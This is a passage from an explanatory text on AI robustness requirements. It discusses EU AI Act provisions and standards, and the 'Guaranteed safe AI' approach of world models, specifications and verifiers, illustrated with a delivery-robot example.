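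The words "appropriate" and "as possible" leave much open to interpretation. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The provisions don't require a system to perform well in every situation, and no system could satisfy a law that did. A guarantee over every possible kernel is usually useless, as we saw with the robot that could be robbed on either route.

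Tamponi and colleagues report that the existing European standard on neural networks describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. They object that such general standards let providers decide which disturbances, tests and thresholds count. This matters because following a harmonized standard creates a legal presumption that a system complies. They propose keeping shared principles but adding standards for particular fields, with a list of relevant disturbances for each and a regularly updated collection of test methods.

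DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the new standard's part on accuracy and robustness as a draft and describes it as "not specific to any particular sector". Until standards are ready, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers providers a guide that isn't legally binding.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* includes "unexpected situations" among the things that high-risk systems should withstand. A recital helps interpret the Act but doesn't create duties of its own. The suggested measures include a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it detects certain anomalies or operates outside "predetermined boundaries". Such a mechanism is more realistic than asking for normal performance in unexpected situations, but it needs a reliable detector and a safe way to stop.

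The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect, and to describe "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. If the delivery robot were a high-risk system, its instructions could give the slip rates and the result of the oil test, but the sentence about unforeseen conditions would supply none of the required information.

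### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want much stronger assurances than test results. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes the system's surroundings and its effects on them. A safety specification states a property that the system should have. A verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

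That final qualification limits the guarantee to what is modeled, just as "for every P in U" does in the minimax guarantee. If the robot's world model has no fire door, even a flawless verifier will certify the corridor. The proposal therefore requires the model to include all future effects relevant to the specification. Checking that requirement is at least as hard as checking that U contains the true kernel.

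One objection is that nobody knows how to build such a model for a complicated environment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that includes this approach, says that formal world models "remain challenging to construct". It still supports the work because they could allow precise reasoning about an AI system's effects.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives two partial answers. The first is that the model need not be complete, because how much detail it needs depends on the specification. Suppose the specification is only that the robot's wheels never turn faster than a certain speed, and a mechanical limiter enforces this. The proof then needs a model of only the limiter and the wheels, and it holds regardless of how the doors behave. Proofs of narrow specifications can therefore cover many situations that nobody has listed. They also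 guarantee less, since the robot could roll into an open lift shaft and still meet this specification.

The other answer is to over-approximate, which means modeling more behavior than the real world can produce. Designers who don't know how people will move through a lobby can allow every path at up to running speed. A robot that is safe in this model is safe whichever of those paths people take, so the designers don't have to predict anyone's route. But they do have to know which behavior to exaggerate, because if they allow anything to happen at any moment, the verifier can't certify any useful robot.

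*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model of their environment as they interact with it, while building a simpler symbolic version for formal checks. It cites earlier work on learning world models with measurable abstraction error, an estimate of how much the simplified model gets wrong.

This could usefully replace a guess about the model's accuracy with a measurement, but the measurement still depends on what the robot has experienced. If the robot has never encountered a shut door, leaving the door out of the model adds nothing to the measured error. A team that used this measurement in a safety claim would therefore need to report where and when the robot collected its experience, as the ramp robot's team did for its 400 crossings.
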